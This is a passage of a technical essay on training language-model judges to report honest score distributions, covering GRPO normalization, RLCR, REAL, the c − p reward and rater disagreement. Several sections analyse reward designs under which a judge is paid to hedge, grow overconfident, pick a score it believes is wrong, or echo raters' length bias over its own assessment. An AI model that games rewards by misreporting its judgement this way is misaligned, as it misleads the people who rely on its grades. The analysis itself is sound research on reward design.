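Invalid forecasts received the worst possible score, which accounts for roughly half of the difference between the two Brier-trained models. The pair trained on the logarithmic score gives a cleaner comparison because both versions produced few invalid forecasts, and the gap is just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the probabilities were still significantly worse with division, but the accuracy of the top choice wasn't significantly different. The models trained with division were more confident, and most of the damage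 was to calibration.

These models forecast news events, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on a judge that rates on a 1–5 scale. But the proposition covers any fixed set of outcomes and any strictly proper score, including the ranked probability score.

### Centring without dividing

Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation fixes this problem. It preserves the direction of the average update for every reward in the earlier sections, so the best report is the one the reward table or scoring rule implies. GRPO without this division, sometimes called Dr. GRPO, needs no extra model or data. RLOO and PPO would also work.

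Division became standard for tasks where it does less harm. In mathematics, a problem usually has one correct answer, so its labels don't disagree and a vote has nothing to distort. Division changes how much each problem counts but not which answer is best.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that dividing by the standard deviation also has an advantage, because it equalizes the variance of the updates across prompts, but it gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts. Under the paper's arcsine formula, a small improvement on a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. Some trainers may want that emphasis on hard problems.

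*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise. If the true values are close together, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise. The paper concludes that this normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. Normalization made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. A judge's labels are usually noisy, which is another reason not to divide by the standard deviation.

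Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can also weaken the KL penalty. In Vojnovic and Yun's large-group analysis, it effectively multiplies the penalty's coefficient β by that standard deviation, which shrinks as the model concentrates on one output. The penalty therefore weakens when it would be most needed to preserve variety.

A trainer who wants updates of a predictable size can divide them all by one number computed from the whole batch. When the batch has many items, that number barely depends on any one label, so dividing by it rescales the updates without favouring particular reports.

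### Rewarding the frequencies themselves

Removing the division doesn't prevent collapse, because the average reward for a single score is still linear. Sinha and colleagues propose changing the objective by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. Outputs then settle at frequencies proportional to their average rewards. In a two-dimensional grid task with several equally good destinations, the change reduced the distance to the target frequencies from 0.028 to 0.003.

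The experiments didn't test a judge, but if the result applies to one, exact match would make the frequencies of its scores match its belief, because the average reward for a score is its probability. Half credit would instead give frequencies of about (0.23, 0.17, 0.12, 0.24, 0.25) for the split belief, much flatter than the evidence supports.

The method also fails for an exact-match reward if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. All gradings that match the label have the same score, so they have the same frequency and their rewards grow by the same factor. The division cancels that factor and leaves the ordinary GRPO advantages.

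Another approach rewards a group of outputs for reproducing a target distribution. Gao and colleagues analyse a reward equal to twice the target share of an answer, minus the fraction of the other samples that gave the same answer. On average, the group earns the most when its answer frequencies match the target. But each sample's reward now depends on the others, so even subtracting the group's mean reward distorts the incentive. In a group of two, both samples receive the same penalty for agreeing, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves a reward that favours the answer with the largest target share.

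The paper tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people who gave each answer. With two samples per question, centred GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49, because the model converged on the majority answer. The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, which credits each sample with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08. Larger groups help GRPO only partly. If the split belief is the target, the paper's formula for groups of eight gives frequencies of about (0.46, 0, 0, 0.15, 0.39).

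Even if a judge's grade frequencies match its honest probabilities, estimating them takes many gradings. After 100 gradings of the same answer, the estimate of a 34 percent probability still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A judge can instead write out its five probabilities in one grading, and a strictly proper score can reward those probabilities directly.

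## Training a judge to report a distribution, and the results

A trainer can measure a judge's uncertainty in four ways. The judge can write a probability for every score, or write one score and its confidence in that score. The trainer can also read the probabilities the judge assigned to the score digits, or have it grade the same answer many times and look at the spread. Each method needs its own reward, because a reward that works for one can distort what the judge reports under another.

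### Probabilities the judge writes down

In the most direct method, the judge ends its grading with five numbers, such as 34, 8, 6, 21 and 31 percent. A program reads them, computes the ranked probability score (RPS) against the label, and uses its negative as the reward. This report earns about −1.00 if the label is 5 and −0.62 if it is 4. As shown earlier, if these percentages match the judge's belief, no other report earns more on average, so the trainer doesn't have to decide how much to reward a near miss.

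The trainer doesn't have to choose a summary before training either. A program can compute the mode (1), the median (4) or the rounded mean (3) from the same five numbers. A developer who later needs a different summary can change one line of code, whereas a judge trained on single scores would have to be retrained.

Training with a proper score favours reasoning that uncovers useful evidence, as well as honest reporting of what the judge finds. An honest report of the split belief has an average RPS of 0.93. If a more careful reading of the task told the judge whether the label is a 1, but didn't help it separate the other four scores, the average RPS of an honest report would fall to 0.35.

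The program needs a rule for malformed output. If an invalid report earns the worst possible score, −4 here, breaking the format never pays.

Language models can learn to write distributions this way, as the news forecaster ALPHABET did for future events. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write three different answers to a question with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If a judge listed all five scores on a five-point scale, it would always include the correct one, so the first term would be constant. The second term would be one fifth of the Brier penalty, which is strictly proper.

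In one of Puri and colleagues' tasks, the model lists plausible diagnoses for a patient's symptoms, and several can be correct. They compared their model with one trained to give a single diagnosis and a confidence, which they sampled three times. Their model scored 0.77 on their measure of correct answers per set, against 0.65 for the single-answer model, and used 510 tokens to give three answers instead of 1,378. But its first diagnosis was correct only 43 percent of the time, against 55 percent for the single-answer model. On questions with one correct answer and some of the evidence removed, its first answer did slightly better, at 19 percent against 17. Asking for alternatives can therefore lower the accuracy of the top choice, so a developer who wants a distribution and a good single score should test both.

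Written probabilities also give training little guidance. The reward scores the list as a whole and doesn't indicate which of the five numbers to change, so training has to determine that by sampling different lists and comparing their rewards.

### A score with a stated confidence

A judge could write just one probability, its confidence that its score is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models this way to answer questions, with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

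c − (q − c)²

The first term is exact match and the second is a Brier penalty on the confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward doesn't favor giving an answer that is sure to be wrong with a confidence of zero, even though that confidence would be perfectly accurate. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the answer's true chance of being correct. When each answer is reported with that confidence, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

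If an answer has probability p of being correct, reporting p as the confidence incurs an average penalty of p(1 − p). The average exact-match reward is p, so subtracting the penalty leaves p², which grows with p. For the split belief (0.34, 0.08, 0.06, 0.21, 0.31), the best output is therefore the most probable score, 1, with a confidence of 34 percent, for an average reward of 0.116.

The theorem depends on the size of the penalty. If a trainer doubles the Brier term to emphasize calibration, the average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which falls as p rises from 0 to 0.25. The judge would then average −0.109 by reporting a score of 1 with 34 percent confidence and −0.053 by reporting a score of 3 with 6 percent confidence, so it would get the highest reward by reporting the score least likely to be right.

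As Damani and colleagues point out, a logarithmic penalty fails even without doubling because it has no upper limit. On the split belief it also makes 3 the best score, with an average reward of −0.17 against −0.30 for 1. A certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, which is more than the average reward for any answer with less than about a 65 percent chance of being correct. The theorem extends to other bounded proper rules if the reward for correctness is large enough to outweigh the change in the penalty.

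#### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the evidence was often incomplete. They then tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other collections:

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
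|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Exact match only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Exact match plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But the comparison with exact match slightly favors RLCR, since the exact-match model had no training in stating a confidence. The separate confidence model, which learned to predict which of the first model's answers were correct, is a stronger baseline. Its Brier penalty on HotpotQA was 0.22, against 0.21 for RLCR, and on mathematics problems it did slightly better than RLCR, 0.15 against 0.17. RLCR's main practical advantage is that it needs one model instead of two.

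A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell which questions it is likely to get right. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and always stated a confidence of 62.1 percent would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier penalty of 0.235. RLCR's Brier penalty of 0.21 is better, but not by much.

The reward affected calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the exact-match model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model achieved 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis. But outside HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100 percent, so it was still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

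#### Partial credit breaks the theorem

The theorem assumes that the answer earns credit only for being exactly right. A trainer of an ordinal judge might keep half credit for a one-point miss and add RLCR's Brier term, with the confidence still referring to an exact match. With honest confidences, the average rewards for the split belief are:

| Score | Honest confidence | Half credit alone | Half credit minus the Brier penalty |
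|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.380 | 0.156 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.280 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.205 | 0.149 |
| 4 | 21% | 0.395 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 31% | 0.415 | 0.201 |

Adding the confidence changes the best score from 5 to 4, which earns 0.229 against 0.201. Even a 2, with an 8 percent chance of being right, now earns more than a 5. The average reward for reporting r with an honest confidence is

p(r)² + ½[p(r − 1) + p(r + 1)]

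The Brier term cuts the value of an exact match from p(r) to p(r)² but doesn't change the partial credit from neighbouring labels, so it increases the incentive to hedge. For the answer with the missing warning, it lowers the near-miss credit above which a 4 beats a 5 from 0.43 to 0.28.

The problem remains if the confidence is a prediction of the credit, which can be 0, ½ or 1. The best score is still 4, with an average of 0.249 against 0.225 for a 5, because the credit for a 4 is easier to predict. Using the same yes-or-no event for both terms solves the problem. If the score earns 1 for landing within one point of the label, and the confidence is the probability of that event, the theorem applies with "correct" redefined as "within one point". The judge then reports the centre of the most probable window and that window's probability.

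Reporting a full distribution avoids the conflict even when the trainer keeps half credit. Suppose the judge writes a score and five probabilities, and the reward is half credit for the score minus the RPS of the probabilities. An honest distribution has an average penalty of 0.93 whichever score accompanies it, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice of score, and 5 remains best. In RLCR, by contrast, the judge's confidence is the probability that its score is exactly right. That probability depends on the score, so the judge can lower its penalty by choosing a score that is almost certainly wrong.

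### The model's own token probabilities

A trainer who can read the probabilities a judge assigns to the score digits gets a distribution without asking the judge to report one. After ordinary training, that distribution tends to be far too narrow. Damani and colleagues used the exact-match model's probability for its own answer as a confidence, and the calibration error was 0.36. Like Wang and colleagues, they attribute this to the model committing to an answer while it reasons.

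#### REAL's reward and gradient

*REAL* builds its reward from the digit probabilities. After the judge has written its reasoning, the method computes the mean score ŷ by weighting each digit by its probability. If the label is y, the reward for that reasoning is

−(ŷ − y)² + λ ln π(y)

where π(y) is the probability of the label's digit and λ is a weight, set to 1 in the main experiments.

A digit probability is not an action that the judge samples. It depends directly on the model's parameters, so the reward itself changes when training changes the model. Let π(t) be the probability of writing reasoning t, and let R(t) be the reward that follows it. The average reward is the sum of π(t)R(t) over all possible reasoning, and the product rule gives its gradient two parts:

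Σ R(t)∇π(t) + Σ π(t)∇R(t)

The first part makes reasoning that led to high rewards more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The second adjusts only the probabilities of the digits that follow the reasoning. For example, if the label is 5 and the mean is 3.9, it shifts probability towards higher digits. The standard method omits the second part because it treats the reward for a given output as fixed.

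The first part also gains information. Suppose two pieces of reasoning both end in a 5, which matches the label, but the model gave that 5 a probability of 90 percent after one and 80 percent after the other. Exact match and squared error on the written score reward them equally, while *REAL* can reward them differently.

The experiments started from a judge built on Mistral-7B, which supervised training had already taught to predict scores. They measured the correlation between its scores and the reference scores on four benchmarks. The averages, multiplied by 100, were:

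| Training | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.2 | 62.2 |
| Exact match | 64.1 | 62.7 |
| Squared error on the decoded score | 63.4 | 62.6 |
| *REAL* | 67.9 | 66.2 |

The decoded score is the most likely digit. Replacing exact match with squared error on that digit gained nothing, so giving a 4 more credit than a 1 when the correct score is 5 wasn't enough by itself. Using the probabilities of all the digits helped, and the gain came from unfamiliar benchmarks. On the benchmark closest to the training data, *REAL* scored 93.2 and exact match scored 93.7.

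The correlation was still 67.3 without the second part of the gradient, and 66.7 when that part had full weight instead of the default 0.01. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing better reasoning, probably because supervised training had already tuned the digits. The method also needed many samples, since the correlation was only 63.7 with four pieces of reasoning per item instead of sixteen.

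#### Whether REAL rewards an honest distribution

The squared-error term targets only the mean, which is 3.07 for the split belief. The judge would get the same squared error by reporting its honest probabilities or by putting 93 percent on 3 and 7 percent on 4, because both give that mean. Training on this term alone can therefore produce a judge that reports a good mean but misstates its uncertainty.

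The second term fixes this in principle. It is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, and honest probabilities are also among the best reports for the squared error. The sum of the two is therefore highest on average only when the digit probabilities equal the judge's belief. In the experiments, however, the method also divides the advantages in the first part of the gradient by their spread in each group. As the previous section showed, this can favour overconfident reports even under a proper score.

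The results don't show whether the digit probabilities became more honest, because correlation doesn't measure honesty. The paper proves that the conditional mean maximizes Pearson correlation, but any linear rescaling of it with a positive slope achieves the same correlation. The root mean squared error fell from 1.10 to 0.97, which is better evidence that the means themselves improved. A test of the distributions would compare the digit probabilities with how often each label occurred.

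#### The c − p reward

A much simpler reward can also make the digit probabilities match the judge's belief. The judge samples a score and receives a reward of c − p, where c is 1 if the score is correct and 0 if not, and p is the probability the judge assigned to that score. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) traces this reward to an open-source model by Anthony Maio and derives its effect.

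Let q(r) be the judge's probability of giving score r, as distinct from its belief p(r). The average reward for sampling r is p(r) − q(r). If a judge with the split belief gave every score a probability of 20 percent, it would earn 0.14 on average for a 1, which it believes has a probability of 34 percent, and −0.14 for a 3, which it believes has a probability of 6 percent. Training makes underused scores more likely and overused ones less likely until q equals p, where every score earns zero on average. With an exact-match reward, training instead keeps shifting the probabilities until the judge collapses to a single score.

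In terms of gradients, the reward for one label y is c(r) − q(r), where c(r) is 1 if r = y. Averaging the usual update over sampled scores gives

Σ q(r)[c(r) − q(r)]∇ln q(r) = Σ [c(r) − q(r)]∇q(r) = −½∇Σ [q(r) − c(r)]²

because q(r)∇ln q(r) = ∇q(r). The last sum is the Brier penalty, so the expected update is half the update that would reduce that penalty directly.

This reward also depends on the model's parameters, but here the trainer must treat it as a constant when computing the gradient. Adding the second part of *REAL*'s gradient would make training maximize the average c − p reward, which honest probabilities don't maximize. For the split belief, the maximum is at (0.27, 0.14, 0.13, 0.205, 0.255), which is flatter than the evidence supports. Whether to differentiate through the reward is therefore part of its definition, and a developer who copies the formula into a different training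 program can end up with a different incentive.

### The spread of repeated samples

A trainer who can see only the scores a judge writes can still train the judge so that the frequencies of its scores match its belief. To do this, the trainer gives each sample a reward that depends on the other samples in its group. For an ordinal scale, the formula for this reward comes from the RPS.

If a judge gives score r with frequency π(r), the distance form of the RPS described earlier becomes, for label y:

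RPS = Σ π(r)|r − y| − ½ Σ Σ π(r)π(s)|r − s|

To reduce the RPS, the trainer needs to know how it changes when one score becomes slightly more frequent. The derivative of −RPS with respect to π(r) is

−|r − y| + Σ π(s)|r − s|

The factor of one half disappears because π(r) appears twice in the double sum, once for each member of the pair. The second term is the average distance from r to another sample, which the trainer can estimate from the rest of the group. With G samples, the reward for sample i is therefore

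−|r_i − y| + (the mean of |r_i − r_j| over the other G − 1 samples)

Suppose the label is 5 and four gradings give 1, 4, 5 and 5. The 1 gets a reward of −4 + 11/3 = −0.33, the 4 gets −1 + 5/3 = 0.67, and each 5 gets 0 + 5/3 = 1.67. The 5s still get the highest reward, but the 1 is penalized much less than it would be under absolute error, because it differs from the other gradings.

This reward, averaged over labels, makes collapse to a single score unstable. Suppose a judge with the split belief gives the median, 4, in seven of eight gradings and a 1 in the other. The 1 has an average error of 2.07 but is 3 points from every other sample, so its average reward is 3 − 2.07 = 0.93. Each 4 has an average error of 1.55 and an average distance of 3/7 from the other samples, so its average reward is 3/7 − 1.55 = −1.12. Training makes the 1 more frequent until the score frequencies match the judge's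 belief, when every score has an average reward of zero.

As with the earlier reward for matching a target distribution, subtracting the group's average reward partly cancels the reward for being different. With G samples in the group, the distance to the other samples keeps (G − 2)/(G − 1) of its intended weight relative to the distance to the label. With two samples this fraction is zero, and the judge collapses onto the median. With eight it is 6/7, and the split belief leads to frequencies of about (0.31, 0.09, 0.07, 0.25, 0.28). If there are at least three samples, multiplying the mean distance to the other samples by (G − 1)/(G − 2) before subtracting the average corrects the error exactly. The trainer should also not divide by the group's standard deviation, for the reasons in the previous section.

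This algebra guarantees the average direction of training but not its speed. The reward estimates a distribution from a handful of samples, so it will be noisier than a score computed from digit probabilities. Users of the finished judge must also have it grade each answer many times to see the spread of its grades. The method is most attractive when digit probabilities are unavailable, or when the judge's uncertainty lies mainly in which line of reasoning it writes.

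### When labels are known, is reinforcement learning needed?

Reinforcement learning compares sampled outputs because the best output is usually unknown. In a labelled dataset of grades, each example comes with a known label, such as 4, so a program can score the model's whole distribution against that label and adjust every digit's probability at once, without sampling.

Antunes and colleagues base the choice between the c − p reward and direct training on what the trainer observes. In their main example, a model sends court documents to the right office. If the trainer learns only whether the chosen office was correct, and not which one would have been, the c − p reward can use that feedback. When the label is known, training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. They train their own models directly, and for ordered scales they minimize the logarithmic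 penalty plus the RPS.

*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, October 2026) compares direct training with reinforcement learning. The models are small text encoders that read a biomedical passage and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any reasoning. Some questions use ordered scales, such as the severity of side effects in a patient's drug review.

The reinforcement-learning recipe came from Laya, an open model of the same kind. It makes four copies of the model's raw option scores, adds random noise to each, and rewards the resulting distributions with a mixture of the logarithmic and spherical scores, plus the RPS on ordered scales. It then moves the model towards the noise that led to above-average rewards, and also trains it with cross-entropy. Since cross-entropy is the logarithmic penalty, every method in the comparison uses a proper score.

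Deka also applied temperature scaling after training. This standard correction divides the raw option scores by a number fitted on separate labelled examples, which makes all the distributions flatter or sharper. For the more accurate of the two main model designs, the averages over three runs were:

| Training objective | Accuracy | Calibration error after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.2 | 3.8% |
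| Mixture of proper scores, optimized directly | 70.7 | 3.9% |
| Laya's reinforcement-learning recipe | 67.7 | 3.9% |
| The same recipe with an unbiased estimate | 69.2 | 3.7% |
| Noisy scores, differentiated directly | 69.8 | 3.6% |

Accuracy is scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 100. Laya's recipe scored 2.5 points lower than plain cross-entropy, and the unbiased version closed more than half of that gap. Adding the spherical score and the RPS to the logarithmic score did not significantly change accuracy. In the other model design, Laya's recipe had a lower calibration error than cross-entropy before temperature scaling, 7.0 percent against 9.3 percent. Scaling removed that advantage, and no objective was clearly better calibrated afterwards.

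Deka attributes most of the lost accuracy to Laya's recipe dividing the rewards by their spread across the whole batch. This division doesn't turn each item into a vote, as GRPO's can. But the spread shrinks as the recipe reduces the noise during training, and dividing by it inflated the reinforcement-learning part of the update from about 3.6 to 15 times its proper size. Cross-entropy kept a fixed weight, so the noisier reinforcement-learning part outweighed it. Batch-wide division is safe only if the trainer monitors its effect on any other term in the objective.

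For these results, Deka used one encoder and didn't tune the settings separately for each objective. On tasks absent from training, the ranking of the objectives was different and noisier, and calibration was much worse. In a follow-up test of the cross-entropy model, calibration error after scaling was about 17 percent on unfamiliar tasks and 6 percent on familiar ones.

Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence, but it can't undo an ordinal judge's hedging because it never changes the order of the probabilities. In the earlier example with half credit and a KL penalty, the judge gave a 4 more often than a 1 although its evidence favoured the 1, and no temperature can reverse that order.

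The correction may not transfer between datasets either. Antunes and colleagues fitted a temperature on synthetic documents, and this cut calibration error on similar documents from 0.188 to 0.033. But on a public dataset of short requests with four options, the same temperature raised the logarithmic penalty from 0.123 to 0.232.

When a crowd has labelled an item, direct training can use the annotators' distribution as the target. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) did this for its crowd-labelled items, training a model on cross-entropy plus the Brier score. For both scores, this gives the same incentive as training on each annotator's label in turn, without the noise from drawing one label at a time. The model passes its input through the same layers up to eight times before it answers. Calibration error rose from 0.082 after three passes to 0.093 after eight, because confidence kept increasing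 after most answers had settled. More computation before a report can therefore make it less honest, even when every pass is trained on a proper score.

When labels are known, reinforcement learning is unnecessary for a judge that scores without reasoning first. It is still useful for a judge that reasons first, because a label doesn't specify what reasoning the judge should have written. *REAL* splits its gradient this way, using sampling to train the reasoning and training the digits directly. A judge that writes its probabilities as text also needs sampling, unless the trainer supplies example distributions to imitate.

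### Turning a distribution back into a score

Many uses of a judge still require one number per answer. The strongest evidence on how to compute it comes from Wang and colleagues, who took digit probabilities from judges without special training and used them to pick the better of two answers. The mean usually worked better than the mode.

On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, they had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B score answers from 1 to 9 without an explanation. Accuracy depended on the summary:

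| Summary | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean, rounded | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Mean, unrounded | 88.0% | 79.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from keeping the mean's decimals. When rounded to a whole score, the mean beats the mode by 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 2.8 for Llama. The mode gave tied scores to 17 percent of GPT-4o's pairs and 35 percent of Llama's, and the unrounded mean picked the right winner in about 70 percent of those ties. On a second benchmark, GPT-4o's rounded mean and median did no better than its mode. The results therefore give good reason to keep the decimals when comparing answers, but only weak reason to prefer the mean to the mode when a judge must report a whole score.

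Explanations reduced the mean's advantage over the mode. When Llama wrote an explanation before scoring, the mean's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 72.7 percent and the mode's from 72.2 to 69.6 percent. The distribution was narrower after an explanation, so the mean added less information. None of these judges had been trained on a proper score, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would preserve the spread after an explanation.

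Some uses of a judge depend on its distribution being honest, which neither accuracy nor the number of ties measures. Liu and colleagues combine several judges into one reward, giving more weight to those whose digit probabilities are more concentrated and dropping answers on which the judges strongly disagree. This combination trained better models than any single judge, while a plain average of the judges' scores did not beat the best one. But if one of the judges had trained on exact match until its scores collapsed, its digit probabilities would be concentrated on every answer, and it would get the most weight regardless of how strong its evidence was.

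## What an honest prediction of a label leaves out

Every reward described so far compares the judge's report with a label. The judge therefore gets the most reward by predicting what the rater will write, including the rater's mistakes. A strictly proper rule makes the judge's honest prediction of the rating its best report, but that prediction can differ from its honest opinion of the work.

### An answer that deserves a 2 and usually gets a 4

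Suppose an answer is long, fluent and mostly padding. By the rubric it deserves a 2, and the judge has enough evidence to tell. But the people who supply the labels tend to favour long answers, and earlier training has taught the judge to expect a 4 from them. Its belief about the label might be:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 20% | 15% | 50% | 10% |

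Under the ranked probability score (RPS), the average penalty is 0.565 for reporting this distribution and 1.50 for reporting a 2 with certainty. If the judge can give only one score, the best report is 4 under exact match or absolute error and 3 under squared error, so none of these rewards favours a 2.

Testing the judge on new labels from the same raters wouldn't expose the problem. When it gives a 4 a probability of 50 percent, half of those answers do get a 4, so it looks calibrated. Telling the judge in its prompt to ignore length wouldn't help much either. Whitehouse and colleagues give their pairwise judges this instruction, but if a trainer combined it with labels from raters who favour length, the reward would train the judge to disregard it. To get the judge to report a 2, the trainer has to change the labels, for example by giving experts enough time to check the answers before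 rating them.

It isn't always clear that the raters are wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that people may reasonably disagree about how an answer's length affects its helpfulness. They separate three reasons why ratings vary: raters interpret the task differently, make careless errors, and sometimes find several options reasonable but have to pick one.

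A proper scoring rule can't distinguish these reasons because it uses only the rating each rater gave. The labels split evenly between 2 and 4 if half the raters firmly believe in each score, or if every rater finds both defensible and picks one at random, so the honest report is the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. A later version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced single choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings.

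### One rating, a majority or an average

When several people rate each answer, the trainer also has to decide what to use as the label. Suppose five raters give an answer 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, and these proportions are typical of the wider group of raters. The trainer could use each rating as a separate label, take the majority, or round the mean of 3.2 to the nearest score. If the judge knows how raters tend to split on such answers but not which five will rate this one, its honest distributions are:

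| Label | Label from these five ratings | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | 2 or 4 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Majority | 4 | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Rounded mean | 3 | 8.7% | 57.6% | 33.7% |

The judge reports how raters divide only when each label is one person's rating. With majority labels, its probabilities describe the result of a vote, so they depend on the size of the panel. If 101 people rated each answer, the honest probability of a 4 would rise to about 98 percent, even though 40 percent of raters would still give a 2. With rounded means, the most probable label is a 3, which none of the raters gave. A reader of that report would probably picture a mediocre answer instead of one that divides people.

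Training on single ratings preserves the disagreement only if the judge can express it. A judge that names one score and is rewarded only for an exact match answers 4 whether the labels are single ratings or majorities. Under squared error, the best whole score is 3 whether the labels are single ratings or their unrounded average, because both have the same expected value.

A full distribution trained on single ratings doesn't show whether the raters disagree or the judge is uncertain. If the judge reports 40 percent for a 2 and 60 percent for a 4, the raters may be split in those proportions, or they may all agree and the judge doesn't know which score they chose. Collecting two ratings per answer would separate these cases, because two raters would match 52 percent of the time in the first and always in the second. A trainer who needs to know the difference could have the judge also predict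 whether two raters will agree, and reward that prediction with a proper scoring rule.

Majority votes remove some noise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders. Majority votes among the models also agreed more with individual humans than the average model did. But a small panel's majority can be unreliable. *Human-Residual Steering* cites ChaosNLI, which collected 100 labels per item for selected examples from two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. The majority of the 100 labels differed from the original majority for 25 percent of the examples from one dataset and 32 percent from the other.

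### Fitting a judge to individual ratings

*Human-Residual Steering* trains on the individual ratings. It starts with the probabilities a language model assigns to the possible scores without any written reasoning. At one layer, a small added component uses the model's internal activations and its original distribution over the scores to predict a correction to the activations. The remaining layers turn the corrected activations into a new distribution. Training adjusts only the added component, not the model's weights. For ordered scales, it minimizes the RPS averaged over each item's ratings, using ordinary gradients instead of reinforcement learning.

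The experiments covered 14 sets of ratings, 11 of them on ordered scales, for tasks such as summarization and conversation. Ten of the 14 sets had three raters per item. The main measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted distribution and the observed ratings, which is 0 if they are identical and 0.83 if they don't overlap. For a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced the average distance from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that only adjusted the judge's output probabilities reached 0.377. Fine-tuning the model did slightly better than the method, at 0.338, but trained about 88 times as many parameters. The method also raised the judge's average Spearman correlation with people's mean scores from 0.449 to 0.579.

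Much of the improvement in distance came from learning how raters use the scale. About 85 percent of the ratings of whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources were 5s. On these ratings, the distance fell from 0.772 to 0.159, but adjusting the output probabilities alone reduced it to 0.209. The choice of scoring rule mattered less. On the ordered scales, training with the ranked probability score (RPS) gave an average distance of 0.370, compared with 0.389 for cross-entropy, and the two differed by only 0.002 when tested with the RPS.

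Three ratings are also too few to show what an honest distribution looks like. If 60 percent of all raters would give a 4 and the rest a 2, a judge that reported exactly those proportions would still have an average distance of about 0.20 from the ratings of three people. So part of the remaining distance of 0.352 is probably chance variation in who rated each item. ChaosNLI avoids most of this problem because it has 100 raters per test item, and the method reduced the distance there from 0.371 to 0.198.

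The method needs ratings for each new criterion, and it transferred little between datasets in preliminary tests. It also reproduces the raters' biases, as any accurate prediction of their ratings would. If they favour longer responses, the judge must predict that preference to get a perfect score on this measure.

### Testing judges where raters disagree

Combining ratings can also make a judge look better than the people it imitates when it has only predicted the larger group's answer. If five raters give 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, a judge that answers 4 matches the majority every time, while a rater picked at random from the five matches it 60 percent of the time.

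In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in three software engineering tasks, which were rating code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On the change descriptions that raters disagreed about most, GPT-4's ratings of how well the reason for the change was explained agreed with the median human rating at 0.63, while the humans agreed with each other at only 0.40. But when He and colleagues compared each human with the median of the other raters, agreement rose to 0.57, and the difference from GPT-4 was no longer statistically significant.

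Selecting items because people disagreed about them creates a second distortion. It guarantees low agreement among those people but not between them and a new rater. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 in rating how adequately a summary covered the code. He and colleagues then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to select the disputed summaries. That rater led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, whereas GPT-4-turbo, scored against the same pairs of raters, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

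Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion, though the difference on readability could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently score higher than those judges. For example, on the adequacy of Java summaries they scored between 0.49 and 0.59, while GPT-4-turbo scored 0.58 and a human measured against the rest of the panel scored 0.84.

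Judges also do worse on ordinary conversation when the people labelling it disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn and were unanimous on about a quarter of the turns. A judge using a rating scale scored 0.63 for agreement with the winning label on unanimous turns, but 0.34 where only two of the five had chosen that label. Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares judges with separate groups of annotators and reports large differences between the groups on individual items, which small leaderboards can hide.

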